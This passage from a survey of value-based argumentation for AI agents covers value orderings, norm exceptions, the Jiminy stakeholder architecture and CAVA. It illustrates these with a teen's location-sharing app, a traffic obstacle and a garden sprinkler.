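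Their method also has to rank arguments for which the user has stated no preference. An "optimistic" ranking places every argument as high as the stated preferences allow, and they use it when comparing the best arguments. A "pessimistic" ranking places every argument as low as those preferences allow, and they use it when comparing the worst. For example, Frank might have said only that he prefers security to pleasure, while a pleasure argument for posting and a privacy argument against it attack each other. The optimistic ranking puts privacy level with security and above pleasure, so the agent rejects posting. The pessimistic ranking puts privacy level with pleasure, so the two arguments defeat each other and the agent stays undecided.

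Neither ranking is always more cautious, and in other examples the optimistic one leads to fewer accepted arguments. But here the pessimistic result is easier to defend, because the optimistic agent ranks privacy against pleasure for Frank, who has never compared them himself.

### When the outcome depends on other people

Frank's message makes him safer only if Grace reads it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's transition systems represent this dependence by treating each move as a joint action, which combines one action from each agent involved. In their earlier method, an agent chose the joint action it wanted, argued for its own part in it, and answered the objection that others might act differently. That answer often relied on guesses about the other agents' values.

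Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value Based Reasoning and the Actions of Others* (2016), avoid these guesses by considering all the possible responses to an action. The agent gives each value a numerical weight and works out how much each outcome is worth to it. If *p* is the probability that the others respond as the agent hopes, the expected utility of an action is

*p* × (worth of the hoped-for outcome) + (1 − *p*) × (worth of the worst outcome).

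Using the worst outcome makes this a lower bound when more than two outcomes are possible. The agent does not need to know *p*, because it can compare its actions for every value of *p* from 0 to 1.

The paper illustrates this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both receive 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the other receives 0. Gains and losses are measured relative to a payoff of 1, the least a player can receive by defecting.

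An agent that values only its own money should defect whatever the other player does. The table shows what each outcome is worth to an agent that values the other player's money half as much as its own.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 + ½ × 2 = 3 | −1 + ½ × 4 = 1 |
| Agent defects | 4 − ½ × 1 = 3.5 | 0 |

Cooperating has the higher expected utility if the other player is less than about 67% likely to cooperate. Strangely, this means the agent cooperates only with someone who is fairly likely to exploit it. This follows from the weights, because the other player gains most by defecting against a cooperator. Atkinson and Bench-Capon remark that a parent might feel this way about a child but that most players would not. If the agent also gives guilt the same weight as its own money, cooperating is better at every probability.

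They turn such results into three types of argument: that an action is better than the baseline at every probability, that it is better only within a certain range, or that it is never worse. An opponent can object that the agent has left out a value, included an irrelevant one, weighted one wrongly or misjudged the probability. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is always at least as good as cooperating if the weight on the other player's money is a quarter or less, and cooperating is always at least as good as defecting if the weight is two thirds or more.

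To test the method against human behaviour, they use the Ultimatum Game. One player offers a share of a sum of money to another, who can accept it or leave both with nothing. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues had studied this game in fifteen small-scale societies. Atkinson and Bench-Capon gave seven of these societies weights for six values, including money, generosity and equality, and compared the offers that the model recommended with the most common real ones:

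- For the Lamelara of Indonesia, who hunt whales in large crews, they gave generosity a high weight. The model recommends an equal split, and the most common offer was 50%.
- For the Machiguenga of Peru, who cooperate little outside the family, they counted only the proposer's own money. The model recommends a low offer, and the most common offer was below 25%.
- For the Hadza of Tanzania, who share food reluctantly, the model recommends an equal split when rejection is likely and a low offer when acceptance is likely. In a large camp where people rejected 80% of low offers, the most common offer was an equal split. In a small camp where they rejected 31%, it was 20%.

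The Hadza result is the most informative, because one set of weights fits two different patterns of behaviour. The other results are weak evidence, since Atkinson and Bench-Capon chose the weights after reading about each society and its offers. They also moved the border between a "low" and a "fair" offer from 40% in the 2016 paper to 35% in the 2017 one. The model recommends a fair offer for the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, whose average offer of 38% is fair only under the later border. Atkinson and Bench-Capon accept that a proper test would first measure people's value preferences, for example with a questionnaire, and then predict their offers.

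With numerical weights, this version of value-based argumentation comes close to Elessar, which also adds up weighted effects on values. But Atkinson and Bench-Capon's agent uses only its own weights, so another person's money matters only as far as the agent cares about it. An Elessar agent also considers how much other people care about their own values.

### Values as filters in ASPIC+

In a VAF, an argument is a single unit with a label. ASPIC+, a widely used framework, builds arguments from premises and rules, so an attack can target a premise, a conclusion or the use of a rule. In *Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+*, Wallner, Wyner and Zurek add values to this framework, but use them to decide which arguments an agent can build rather than which attacks succeed.

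Each agent sets a minimum level for each value and rates propositions against it. If a proposition falls below the minimum on any value, the agent removes it from its premises, drops the rules that use it, and adds its negation as a premise. Suppose Harold sets a minimum of 3 for privacy and rates "Frank posts publicly" at 1. His agent then argues against that proposition instead of building arguments from it. Frank's agent has a lower minimum, so it can still use the proposition.

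Under this filter, a high rating on one value cannot make up for a low rating on another. Wallner and colleagues say that a person can accept a claim as true but refuse to argue from it on moral grounds. In the formal system, however, the agent adds the claim's negation, which amounts to denying it. A modeller can prevent this by entering facts as axioms, which the filter does not affect. The value of "truth" serves a similar purpose in a VAF.

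Wallner and colleagues define the collectively accepted arguments as those that every agent accepts. Grace and Harold might both accept that Frank should not post, Grace because strangers could find her son and Harold because he wants privacy. Their shared set may contain the conclusion without either reason for it, so it may lack the arguments needed to defend that conclusion against an objection. An observer cannot work out an agent's values from the propositions it uses, because many combinations of minimum levels and ratings leave the agent with the same propositions.

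### Who decides which action promotes which value?

Each of these methods needs someone to supply the links between actions or arguments and values, and small changes to those links can alter the decision. Sharing with nobody leaves things as they are, so a transition system should arguably label it = for privacy, not + as Singh's version suggests. This change removes the argument for sharing with nobody. If Frank ranks privacy first, he then sends Grace a message instead, as the app does in the original story.

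Such labels can easily be used inconsistently, as two of Singh's slides show. On one, sharing only with Grace promotes safety. On the other, the same option scores zero for Frank's safety, the lowest of the three options compared. The first may refer to Grace's concern for her son and the second to Frank's own concern, but the label "safety" alone does not distinguish them.

Critical questions let people challenge a label, and several researchers have extended this part of the theory. *States, goals and values* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2016) records differences between agents over what counts as promoting a value. *Arguments About Values* (Verheij, 2013) proposes a way to model arguments about which values an outcome promotes or demotes. *Arguing About Preferences And Decisions* (van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues) points out that people can also share a value but disagree about what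 it consists of. These methods make the disagreements explicit, but people still have to settle them.

Vague definitions make that harder. Morgan and Wyner, in *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, systematically reviewed 57 articles and found that many use the word "value" without defining it. The consensus among the rest is that values are "abstract principles that guide behaviour", which is too general to settle whether a message to Grace demotes Harold's privacy. Many articles that draw on Schwartz use only some of his ten values, which can lose the conflicts and affinities his theory describes between them. Definitions of "goal" are even weaker, and it is often unclear whether an agent plans towards a goal or just reaches one by following its values.

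The search in Morgan and Wyner's review required the phrase "value-based reasoning" or "value-based argumentation", so its findings apply more to this tradition than to numerical work such as Elessar. The most common limitation they found was the complexity of reasoning in real environments, followed by doubts about whether a method would work beyond its own examples.

Wrong labels also affect value inference. Suppose an observer sees Frank send his location only to Grace. If "share with nobody" is labelled + for privacy, only the two orderings that put security first explain his choice. If it is labelled = instead, four of the six orderings explain it, and the observer can conclude only that Frank does not put pleasure first.

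## When can an agent's values justify breaking a norm?

A designer can make an agent obey a norm by removing every action that would break it, which computer scientists call regimentation. Frank's app could do this by disabling public posts whenever Harold is nearby. Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, argue against relying on this method, using an example adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A park bans vehicles to keep visitors safe and puts up bollards to enforce the ban. If a visitor has a heart attack, the bollards keep the ambulance out, and the ban then demotes safety, the value it was meant to promote.

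Designers can instead leave the action available and attach a penalty to it. The ambulance could then get in, but the threat of a penalty discourages justified violations as well as unjustified ones. Both methods can work in a closed system, where the designer can list every situation that might arise, but they are unreliable in an open one. Bench-Capon and Modgil therefore want agents to reason about what each norm is for.

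*Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) distinguishes following a norm, which only requires compliant behaviour, from endorsing it because its results fit one's values. An app with public posts disabled can follow Harold's prohibition without being able to endorse it. An agent that weighs norms can endorse the prohibition in general and still break it in an emergency.

### How values justify a norm

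Bench-Capon and Modgil first explain why a society would adopt a norm, using Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper. In summer, each insect can play or work. Work produces enough food for the winter and a feast at the end of it. A transition system gives each insect four arguments:

- **against playing**, because it risks the insect's own life
- **for working**, because it makes the pleasure of the feast possible
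- **for playing**, because it promotes pleasure now
- **against working**, because it demotes pleasure now

An insect that ranks life above pleasure will normally work, and a society of such insects has a reason to forbid play. Insects are still tempted to play, because an idle insect can beg for food in winter. Bench-Capon and Modgil cite simulations that suggest a norm collapses unless members punish both violators and anyone who fails to punish them. The society therefore adopts another norm that forbids giving food away.

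The norm of refusing food is harder to justify because it protects the ant's pleasure but lets the grasshopper die, and Bench-Capon and Modgil consider it selfish to rank one's own pleasure above another's life. They therefore add the value of justice, which the ant promotes by refusing to let the grasshopper live off its work. An ant that ranks justice above the grasshopper's life can defend letting the grasshopper starve. If the ant instead ranks mercy above justice, as the father does in the parable of the Prodigal Son, it would favour a softer norm, such as giving food only the first time.

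Whether breaking a norm is justified depends heavily on which values the modeller includes. For a feudal society, Bench-Capon and Modgil add culture, generosity and deference, and deference gives the powerless a reason to feed an elite. They rank life first and justice fifth for that society, so the ordering no longer supports letting the grasshopper starve.

### How an agent argues for an exception

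Most of the time, an agent can simply follow its norms. Bench-Capon and Modgil take from the philosopher R. M. Hare the idea that norms store the conclusions of earlier moral reasoning, and that an unusual case calls for fresh reasoning. In their approach, the agent then:

1. lists its possible actions, including forbidden ones, and how others might respond
2. works out which values each outcome promotes or demotes
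3. uses its value ordering to compare complying with each way of violating the norm
4. stores the main features of the case as an exception, if it decides on a violation

A designer could not write all the exceptions to a norm in advance. The rule that birds can fly fails for penguins, injured birds and birds with their feet set in concrete, and one can always think of another case. Legal systems have principles for resolving conflicts between rules, such as preferring the more specific one, but these help only if another rule covers the case.

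### The road traffic example

British law requires drivers to keep left, which promotes progress and safety. But drivers regularly have to move right, for example to pass a parked car. Bench-Capon and Modgil use this case to show how an agent can decide whether to break a norm and how to break it.

In the paper's main case, a stationary obstacle blocks one driver's lane, another car is approaching, and both cars can stop safely. Each driver can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, which gives 25 joint actions. The five values at stake are each driver's progress, each driver's safety, and the safety of pedestrians.

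| Driver's action | Oncoming driver's action | Values demoted |
|---|---|---|
| Continue or slow down (complies) | any | driver's own progress and safety |
| Stop (complies) | any | driver's own progress |
| Change lane (violates) | continue or slow down | both drivers' progress and safety |
| Change lane (violates) | stop | oncoming driver's progress |
| Change lane (violates) | change lane | oncoming driver's progress and safety |
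| Change lane (violates) | mount the pavement | possibly pedestrians' safety |
| Mount the pavement (violates) | any | possibly pedestrians' safety |

A driver who complies always loses some progress, and the only safe way to comply is to stop. Changing lane works well if the oncoming driver stops, but causes a head-on collision if that driver keeps going. Bench-Capon and Modgil expect most people to obey the norm here. A driver who cares enough about progress might pull out and hope that the other driver is less reckless.

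If no car is coming, changing lane demotes none of the five values. It is therefore better under every value ordering than stopping, which demotes progress, or mounting the pavement, however unlikely it is that anyone is walking there. If a car is coming, the decision depends on the driver's value ordering and on a guess about the other driver.

The example is less helpful when every way of breaking a norm harms the same value. Suppose Harold goes missing in Times Square. Frank could publicly post the corner where he last saw Harold, or everywhere Harold went that day. Both posts break the prohibition, demote Harold's privacy and promote his safety, so they have the same labels, although the first reveals much less. Bench-Capon and Modgil accept that including degrees of promotion may be desirable, but say that researchers have not agreed on how to do it.

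### Which values and orderings are acceptable?

A driver who ranks progress above everyone's safety could use the same reasoning to justify pulling out into traffic. Bench-Capon and Modgil therefore require a moral agent to have both acceptable values and an acceptable ordering of them. More than one ordering can be acceptable, since societies differ and change, but an ordering is unacceptable if, for example, it lets an ant with food to spare refuse to pay a grasshopper it asked to sing for payment.

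They suggest finding acceptable value orderings in a society's court decisions and in stories with a moral. They advise against data mining because it finds rules that many cases support, whereas one decision by a high court can establish an exception. They also warn that giving every agent the same ordering would impose the designer's morality on all of them.

These sources show what a society approves of, which may not be right. The courts and stories of a feudal society would presumably support deference. Bench-Capon and Modgil want agents to make choices acceptable to the societies they act in, and their method cannot guarantee more than that.

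### Jiminy: looking for agreement among stakeholders

People with a stake in the same device may want it to follow different norms. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018) propose an architecture in *Building Jiminy Cricket* in which each stakeholder supplies its own norms. A program then builds arguments from these norms and looks for an agreement.

In their example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. It can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. The stakeholders disagree:

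- The family's norms favour telling the parents (responsibility) and then leaving the police out of it (autonomy).
- The manufacturer's norms are against reporting customers unless the law requires it (privacy).
- The legal system's norms require a report to the police (legality).

The teenager argues that medical use would not be illegal, but the home has observed that the use is recreational. Two preferred extensions remain, one for alerting the police and one against.

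Every attack succeeds here, unlike in a VAF, and the value ordering only helps to choose between the extensions afterwards. Liao and colleagues rank legality first and health last. If the program compares the highest-ranked value in each extension, it prefers the one that includes legality, and the home alerts the police. If it compares the lowest-ranked values, the extensions tie because both include health. The outcome therefore depends on the method of comparison as well as the ordering.

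Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, no longer use a general ordering of values or stakeholders, because people may not agree on one. Their program looks for conflicting obligations at up to four levels:

1. It evaluates each stakeholder's arguments separately and compares the results.
2. It puts all the arguments into one framework, where they can defeat one another.
3. It pools the norms, so that one argument can combine norms from several stakeholders.
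4. It applies rules about which stakeholder takes priority in which context.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes the priority rules as a last resort. Frank's case would not need them, because a message to Grace satisfies both of his norms.

Liao and colleagues' main example is a smart speaker that detects a serious danger to society. The household wants it to protect privacy but also to report such threats. The manufacturer wants it to collect data without permission in this situation, and the device must also comply with the law. After the second level, the speaker still has to choose whether to collect data and report the threat or to protect privacy.

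Pooling the norms produces a new argument, so the speaker now has three incompatible sets of obligations. The argument combines one of the manufacturer's norms, under which a company registered in Norway counts as doing business there, with a legal norm that requires such companies to follow the GDPR, the European data protection law. The priority rules then put the law above the manufacturer because the device collects data, and above the household because there is a threat. The speaker complies with the law and the GDPR, reports the threat, and rejects the obligation to protect the household's privacy.

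This result is strange, since the GDPR itself protects personal data. It arises because the example treats complying with the law and protecting privacy as incompatible, and argumentation cannot correct a conflict that the modeller should not have included. Pooling works better in another version of the example, which replaces the GDPR norm with a legal permission not to protect privacy. The permission overrides the obligations that conflict with it, and the third level resolves the conflict without ranking any stakeholder.

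In an extended abstract of *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues give two reasons not to have the designer settle such conflicts before the device is sold: stakeholders can change during its lifetime, and their method records who supported which decision. Elessar also deals with norms from several people, but resolves conflicts by comparing numerical payoffs.

### Choosing norms by the values they support

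If agents often have good reasons to break a norm, it may be better to change the norm. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues use values at this earlier stage, when an authority decides which norms to adopt. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (2017) starts from a society's value preferences and gives each value *v* a utility *u*(*v*), which is higher for preferred values. The value support of a set of norms Ω is

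support(Ω) = Σ<sub>*n* ∈ Ω</sub> Σ<sub>*v* ∈ *val*(*n*)</sub> *u*(*v*),

where *val*(*n*) contains the values that norm *n* promotes. In other words, the authority adds up the utilities of each norm's values and then adds up the norms. It can then compare whole sets of norms, such as alternative regulations for border control.

The definition of *val* comes from Bench-Capon's work. Unlike in a VAF, however, utilities are added up, so enough norms for lesser values can outweigh a norm for the most important one.

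The choice of numbers can therefore change which option has the higher total utility, even when the ranking of values stays the same. Suppose the users of a location app rank privacy above security and security above pleasure. The authority must choose between one norm that supports privacy and a pair of norms, one for security and one for pleasure. If privacy, security and pleasure have utilities of 4, 2 and 1, the privacy norm has the higher total, 4 to 3. If the utilities are 4, 3 and 2, the pair does, 5 to 4.

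A norm also counts as supporting a value if it is meant to achieve a goal that promotes the value. By this definition, the ban on vehicles supports safety even while the ambulance waits outside. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) instead scores a norm by whether applying it leads to states that people prefer with respect to the value. This score could reveal the problem with the bollards, but only if the model includes medical emergencies.

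### Who decides which ordering counts?

| Design | What values or priorities determine | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Bench-Capon and Modgil | whether and how an agent breaks a norm | the agent, within limits its society accepts |
| Jiminy, 2018 version | which set of arguments the device follows | a certification authority, or the user if the system is not critical |
| Jiminy, 2023 version | which stakeholder has priority in a context | whoever writes the priority rules |
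| Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues | which norms a society adopts | the society, through the authority that chooses the norms |

None of these designs settles the question completely. Bench-Capon and Modgil's design relies on someone to interpret court decisions and stories. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues assume that a society has value preferences, which leaves open what to do when its members disagree. In 2018, Liao and colleagues called the choice of ordering an open challenge and suggested that stakeholders might need to argue about that too. They also saw a risk of unfairness, because a stakeholder who submits norms after seeing everyone else's may gain an advantage.

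The 2023 version of Jiminy avoids a general value ordering, but its priority rules can have a similar effect. In the speaker's case, putting the law above the household when there is a threat amounts to ranking security above privacy. Liao and colleagues take these rules as given and say that their source depends on the application. Whoever writes the rules therefore has much of the power that Liao and colleagues wanted to avoid giving to any one stakeholder.

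### Could an agent rationalise any violation?

An agent that can argue for breaking one norm may be able to argue for breaking any norm. It could order its values to suit its case, add a new value, exaggerate a benefit or leave out an objection. For example, the ant's refusal to share food looked selfish until justice was added to the list of values.

Another of Bench-Capon and Modgil's examples has the same weakness. The ant promises to pay the grasshopper for singing, but the harvest fails and there is not enough food for both. Bench-Capon and Modgil think the ant could justify either keeping or breaking its promise. To support breaking it, they quote Thomas Aquinas, who held that a person in urgent need may take someone else's property. They admit in a footnote that this argument would also justify the grasshopper stealing from the ant.

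One reply is to limit how an agent may rank values. Bench-Capon and Modgil cite a rule that a moral agent must not put a less important value of its own above a more important value of someone else. This rule stops the ant from ranking its pleasure above the grasshopper's life, but the ant can still appeal to justice, so the values an agent may appeal to need limits as well.

A stricter rule would allow a violation only if every acceptable ordering supports it. A driver could then pass an obstacle on a clear road, but could not pull out in front of another car just because some acceptable ordering favoured progress. But an agent would also have to comply in real dilemmas. For example, the ant would have to pay the grasshopper and starve, even though Bench-Capon and Modgil regard either choice as defensible.

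An agent whose values are limited can still misjudge the facts, as when a driver in a hurry decides that the oncoming car is far enough away. Public justification can help with this. A Jiminy can explain a recommendation by showing how the supporting argument withstands the arguments that attack it, and why it rejected the alternatives. The stakeholders' norms are open to scrutiny, and a stakeholder cannot gain priority based on its own disputed opinion. For example, if a rule gave the manufacturer priority in emergencies, the manufacturer could not trigger it just by declaring an emergency that the household disputes. But an explanation shows only that a decision follows from the norms and facts in the system, not that those are correct. When a car has to act within seconds, people can examine its reasons only afterwards.

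Sanctions discourage agents from breaking norms for trivial benefits, but they also discourage justified violations. Reviewing violations afterwards can reduce this problem, as in Singh's scenario where the network absolves a researcher who broke an agreement in order to protect public health. The reviewers need a record of the agent's reasons, and this record could also be evidence of its user's values. If the reviewers accept the violation, they can add an exception to the norm so that the next agent in that situation does not have to break it.

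## Can the ordering of values be argued over or change with context?

A plain VAF takes each agent's value ordering as given. In *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, Modgil and Bench-Capon (2008) consider this unrealistic. They cite the philosopher John Searle, who held that people more often form preferences while reasoning about what to do than start out with them. For example, Frank may have no preference between privacy and security until he is in Times Square with his uncle.

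In their review of value-based reasoning, Morgan and Wyner find it unclear whether an agent's preferences should stay fixed, and they call for work on how preferences adapt to different situations. Some researchers let agents argue about the ordering of values or about what a value means, while others let the circumstances change the model.

### Arguments that attack attacks

Sanjay Modgil's extended argumentation framework adds one thing to Dung's theory: an argument can attack an attack. Modgil, in *Reasoning about preferences in argumentation frameworks*, starts from the observation that information about preferences is often uncertain and conflicting, so people should be able to argue about it too. Whether an attack succeeds then depends on which other arguments the agent accepts:

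*X* defeats *Y* relative to a set *S* if *X* attacks *Y* and no argument in *S* attacks that attack.

In Frank's original case, B (privacy) attacks A (pleasure), and C (security) attacks B. Suppose the discussion continues:

- **E**: Privacy comes before security here, because Harold is with Frank and can look after him.
- **F**: Security comes before privacy here, because a teenager in a crowd should be easy to find.
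- **G**: E is a better guide than F, because E takes account of who is with Frank and F is only a general rule about crowds.

E attacks C's attack on B. E and F attack each other because they state opposite preferences. G attacks F's attack on E.

| Arguments so far | Preferred extensions | What Frank does |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | {A, C} | posts |
| A, B, C, E | {B, C, E} | stays silent |
| A, B, C, E, F | {B, C, E} or {A, C, F} | undecided |
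| A, B, C, E, F, G | {B, C, E, G} | stays silent |

E cancels C's attack, so B survives and defeats A. Frank still accepts C, as he does in a plain VAF when he puts privacy first. F reopens the question, and G settles it again only because nobody has attacked G. Silence also breaks Frank's promise to Grace, so E and G are in effect his argument for violating a norm. Grace could reply that Harold is about to leave, which would attack E.

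Modgil changes two of Dung's definitions to make this work. An agent that defends an argument with an attack must also defend that attack. A is no longer accepted once E is added, because A's only defence was C's attack on B, and neither A nor C counters E. An agent can also accept both an argument and its attacker only if the attack is one-way and the agent accepts an argument that cancels it. An agent can therefore never accept two arguments that attack each other. If the modeller has A and B attack each other, Frank can't accept both "post" and "do not post".

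### From one attack to a whole ordering

E concerns a single attack in a single situation. Modgil and Bench-Capon use the same device to represent whole value orderings, with arguments on three levels. The bottom level contains the ordinary arguments. The middle level contains an argument for each possible preference between two values. For example, the argument "privacy over security" attacks every attack by a security argument on a privacy argument. The top level contains arguments for complete orderings, which settle the conflicts between opposite preferences.

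A preference on the middle level applies throughout the diagram, so Frank cannot put privacy above security in one place and below it in another. But his preferences can still form a cycle, because "privacy over security" attacks only its opposite. Three values give eight combinations of preferences, two of which are cycles. The top level rules out cycles but can need far more arguments. For Schwartz's ten values, the middle level has 90 arguments and a complete top level has 3,628,800. Modgil and Bench-Capon accept that listing every ordering is impractical for even a moderate number of values. People could instead attack a particular ordering directly, or move up to a fourth level and argue about which ordering to prefer.

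They also prove that a program can translate such a framework into an ordinary Dung framework. It replaces each attack of *X* on *Y* with a chain: *X* attacks "*X* is not acceptable", which attacks "*X* defeats *Y*", which attacks *Y*. An argument about preferences can then attack "*X* defeats *Y*" as it would any other argument. The translation does not change which of the original arguments the agent accepts, so existing algorithms for Dung's theory still apply, including dialogue games in which an ordering emerges as the dispute proceeds.

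People can also raise other objections to the statement "*X* defeats *Y*". Modgil and Bench-Capon propose, as future work, that an argument could survive an attack from another argument for the same value by promoting that value to a greater degree. That might help when Harold goes missing and Frank must choose between posting one street corner and posting Harold's whole route. *Reasoning about Preferences in Structured Extended Argumentation Frameworks*, by Modgil and Prakken, extends attacks on attacks to the structured arguments of ASPIC+.

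### Arguing about what a value means

Frank and Grace could both put security first and still disagree about a public post. Frank might favour it because more people could find him if he got into trouble, and Grace might oppose it because those people include strangers. Arguing about the ordering would not help them, and in a transition system they can only report that their labels differ.

Van der Weide and colleagues let agents give reasons for ranking one outcome above another. They treat a value as a "perspective", which is a ranking of outcomes by how good they are in one respect. An agent breaks an abstract perspective into more concrete ones until each depends on a single attribute that someone can check. If an outcome is better in a concrete respect, that is a reason to think it better in the abstract respect too. Opponents can object that the agent has forgotten a respect, included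 a wrong one or used the wrong attribute.

Security in Frank's case might break down like this:

| Who sees Frank's location | Can his family find him? | Is he hidden from strangers? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | yes | no |
| Grace only | yes | yes |
| Nobody | no | yes |

The message to Grace is more secure than a public post in one respect and more secure than silence in the other, and it is never less secure than either. Frank and Grace should therefore both accept it as the most secure option, even though they mean different things by "secure". They would have to argue further only if the message were unavailable. Their disagreement about what "secure" means was not visible in the earlier model, which gave a public post a single = for security.

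*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) addresses the same problem numerically, with separate ratings of propositions for each agent, as in Wallner and colleagues' version of ASPIC+. Different ratings for a public post would show that Frank and Grace disagree, but not that strangers are the reason.

In an example from Van der Weide and colleagues, a buyer who lives in a suburb is considering a $220,000 house downtown. For this buyer, fun means living centrally and comfort includes quiet. The argument from fun favours moving, and the arguments from comfort and cost favour staying. The buyer ranks cost above fun and fun above comfort, so the argument from cost defeats the argument from fun and the buyer stays. Another person in the example, who thinks fun means being close to nature, could reject the downtown house on grounds of fun.

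Arguments in this system can involve several perspectives. When one argument attacks another, the agent ignores the perspectives they share. The attack fails only if the attacked argument has a remaining perspective that outranks all the attacker's remaining ones. The VAF's rule is unclear when a privacy argument attacks one that promotes both privacy and pleasure. In this system, the agent ignores privacy and only pleasure is left, so the attack fails under every ordering.

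The method can also save work. A transition system with *n* states and *m* values may need *m* × *n*² labels, which is 2,000 labels for 20 states and five values. With perspectives, the modeller ranks the possible values of each attribute once, and a program works out the labels from those rankings.

But a ranking of values doesn't account for how much options differ. Van der Weide and colleagues admit that if cost outranks centrality, a suburban house that is $1 cheaper beats one downtown. Under that ranking, the buyer shouldn't buy any house, because not moving costs nothing. They suggest adding distances between attribute values. They also let a buyer treat any price up to, say, $200,000 as satisfactory, but leave open how an agent could justify the limit it picks.

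### CAVA and the garden sprinkler

McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *CAVA*, build on van der Weide's work and add contexts. CAVA stands for Contextual Argumentation for Value-based Assessment. A model in CAVA has these parts:

- Features are things the agent can observe or measure, such as how much water a sprinkler uses.
- Values are abstract, such as conservation. Each one depends on features or on more concrete values.
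- The root value is the point where all these links end. It can stand for a single ultimate value, such as utility, or simply hold together values that nobody can compare.
- Perspectives are preferences. Some rank the states of a feature (for conservation, using no water is better than using some), and others rank the features or values that feed into a more abstract value.
- Options are the available actions, and an outcome function gives the state of every feature under each option.

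The value ordering of a simple model is the perspective attached to the root value.

In the paper's example, an automatic sprinkler serves two values: functioning, which means keeping the garden watered, and conservation, which means not wasting water. Functioning ranks higher by default. The options have these outcomes:

| | Garden in dry weather | Garden in rain | Water used |
|---|---|---|---|
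| Sprinkler on | watered | watered | some |
| Sprinkler off | not watered | watered | none |

The paper misprints one entry of this function. It gives "not watered" as the amount of water used when the sprinkler is on, but that entry should describe the garden when the sprinkler is off.

A CAVA argument consists of an option, a feature and the chain of values that leads from that feature to the root. The program builds one for every combination, including some that no sensible person would put forward:

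1. Turn the sprinkler on, because of what happens to the garden (functioning).
2. Leave it off, because of what happens to the garden (functioning).
3. Turn it on, because of the water it uses (conservation).
4. Leave it off, because of the water it uses (conservation).

Where the chains of two arguments meet, the perspective at that point determines which argument prevails. McKinlay and colleagues call the result an attack, but it already takes preferences into account, so in a VAF it would count as a defeat.

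In dry weather, argument 1 defeats argument 2 because a watered garden is better for functioning. Argument 4 defeats argument 3 because using no water is better for conservation. Argument 1 also defeats argument 4 because functioning outranks conservation. Only argument 1 is acceptable, so the sprinkler turns on.

Rain activates a context in which the garden is watered even if the sprinkler is off, and functioning is no longer preferred over conservation. Argument 1 no longer defeats argument 2 or argument 4, but argument 4 still defeats argument 3, which leaves arguments 1, 2 and 4 acceptable. One acceptable argument supports turning the sprinkler on, so that option is worth considering. Leaving it off is better because it has an acceptable argument for each of the two values, so the sprinkler stays off.

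### What counts as acceptable in CAVA

CAVA accepts an argument only if that argument itself defeats every argument that defeats it. In Dung's theory, another member of the set can defeat the attacker instead, so the two rules can give different answers. With the defeats that McKinlay and colleagues list for dry weather, Dung's rule would also accept argument 3, since argument 1 defeats its only attacker. The agent would then hold that the sprinkler's water use is a reason to turn it on, which CAVA's rule avoids.

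CAVA also gives up reinstatement where it is useful. If Harold has gone home, the privacy argument against posting is defeated, and in Dung's theory this makes the argument from pleasure acceptable again. In CAVA, the argument from pleasure would have to defeat the privacy argument by itself. A modeller could avoid this by including Harold's departure in a context that changes the outcomes. The drawback McKinlay and colleagues see is that their rule favours options that serve the values as fully as possible, when people often settle for good enough.

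### Does rain change the ordering?

The rain context has to remove the preference for functioning, which is odd because the owner presumably cares about the garden as much as before. Only the garden's need for the sprinkler has changed. But if the preference stayed, argument 1 would still defeat argument 4, leaving arguments 1 and 2. Both options would then be equally acceptable, and the sprinkler might run in the rain. CAVA needs the removal because it does not use a lower-ranked value to break a tie on a higher one, and neither do Black and Atkinson's rules.

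So the apparent change in ordering is partly a change in outcome. Reordering the values in a plain VAF could not reproduce the example, because arguments 1 and 2 both concern functioning, and in a VAF an attack between arguments with the same value succeeds under every ordering.

In *From Contexts to Values*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) study this question in general. Their framework has one set of attacks and a function that switches each attack on or off in each context, such as a stage of a legal procedure. They give a fast method for checking whether a VAF with one set of value labels and a separate value ordering for each context could produce the same pattern. This is rarely possible, and the chance falls quickly as the number of contexts grows. For example, if two arguments attack each other, a VAF cannot reproduce a context that switches off both attacks, because each argument's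 value would have to outrank the other's.

### When an agent needs no ordering

An ordering matters only if the agent's values conflict. In *Values, Preferences, and the Root of Moral Conflict*, Morgan and Wyner (2026) say that a moral conflict arises when no single action respects all of an agent's values, and they use preferences to rank the actions. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) defines conflict similarly for plans, and separates conflicts that depend on the starting situation from those that would arise in any. The sprinkler's conflict depends on the starting situation, since rain removes it.

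Frank's message to Grace improves his security and leaves his pleasure and Harold's privacy as they were. Whether he faces a conflict depends on what respecting a value means. He has no conflict if it means not setting the value back, but he does if it means promoting the value, because the message gives him no particular pleasure. *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (2024) assumes only that an agent acts to reach a situation more compatible with its values than the present one, and the message meets that condition.

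For real conflicts between values, *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* considers having the agent temporarily forget some values until a plan satisfies the rest. This does not settle which values the agent should forget. In dry weather, the sprinkler's controller could forget conservation and turn the water on, or forget functioning and leave it off.

### When contexts collide

When several contexts apply at once in CAVA, a more specific context overrides a less specific one. A context is more specific than another if it has all the other's conditions and at least one more. The default context has no conditions, so every other context overrides it. Elessar also ties its users' value preferences to contexts, but a CAVA context can change the outcomes, features and values in the model as well.

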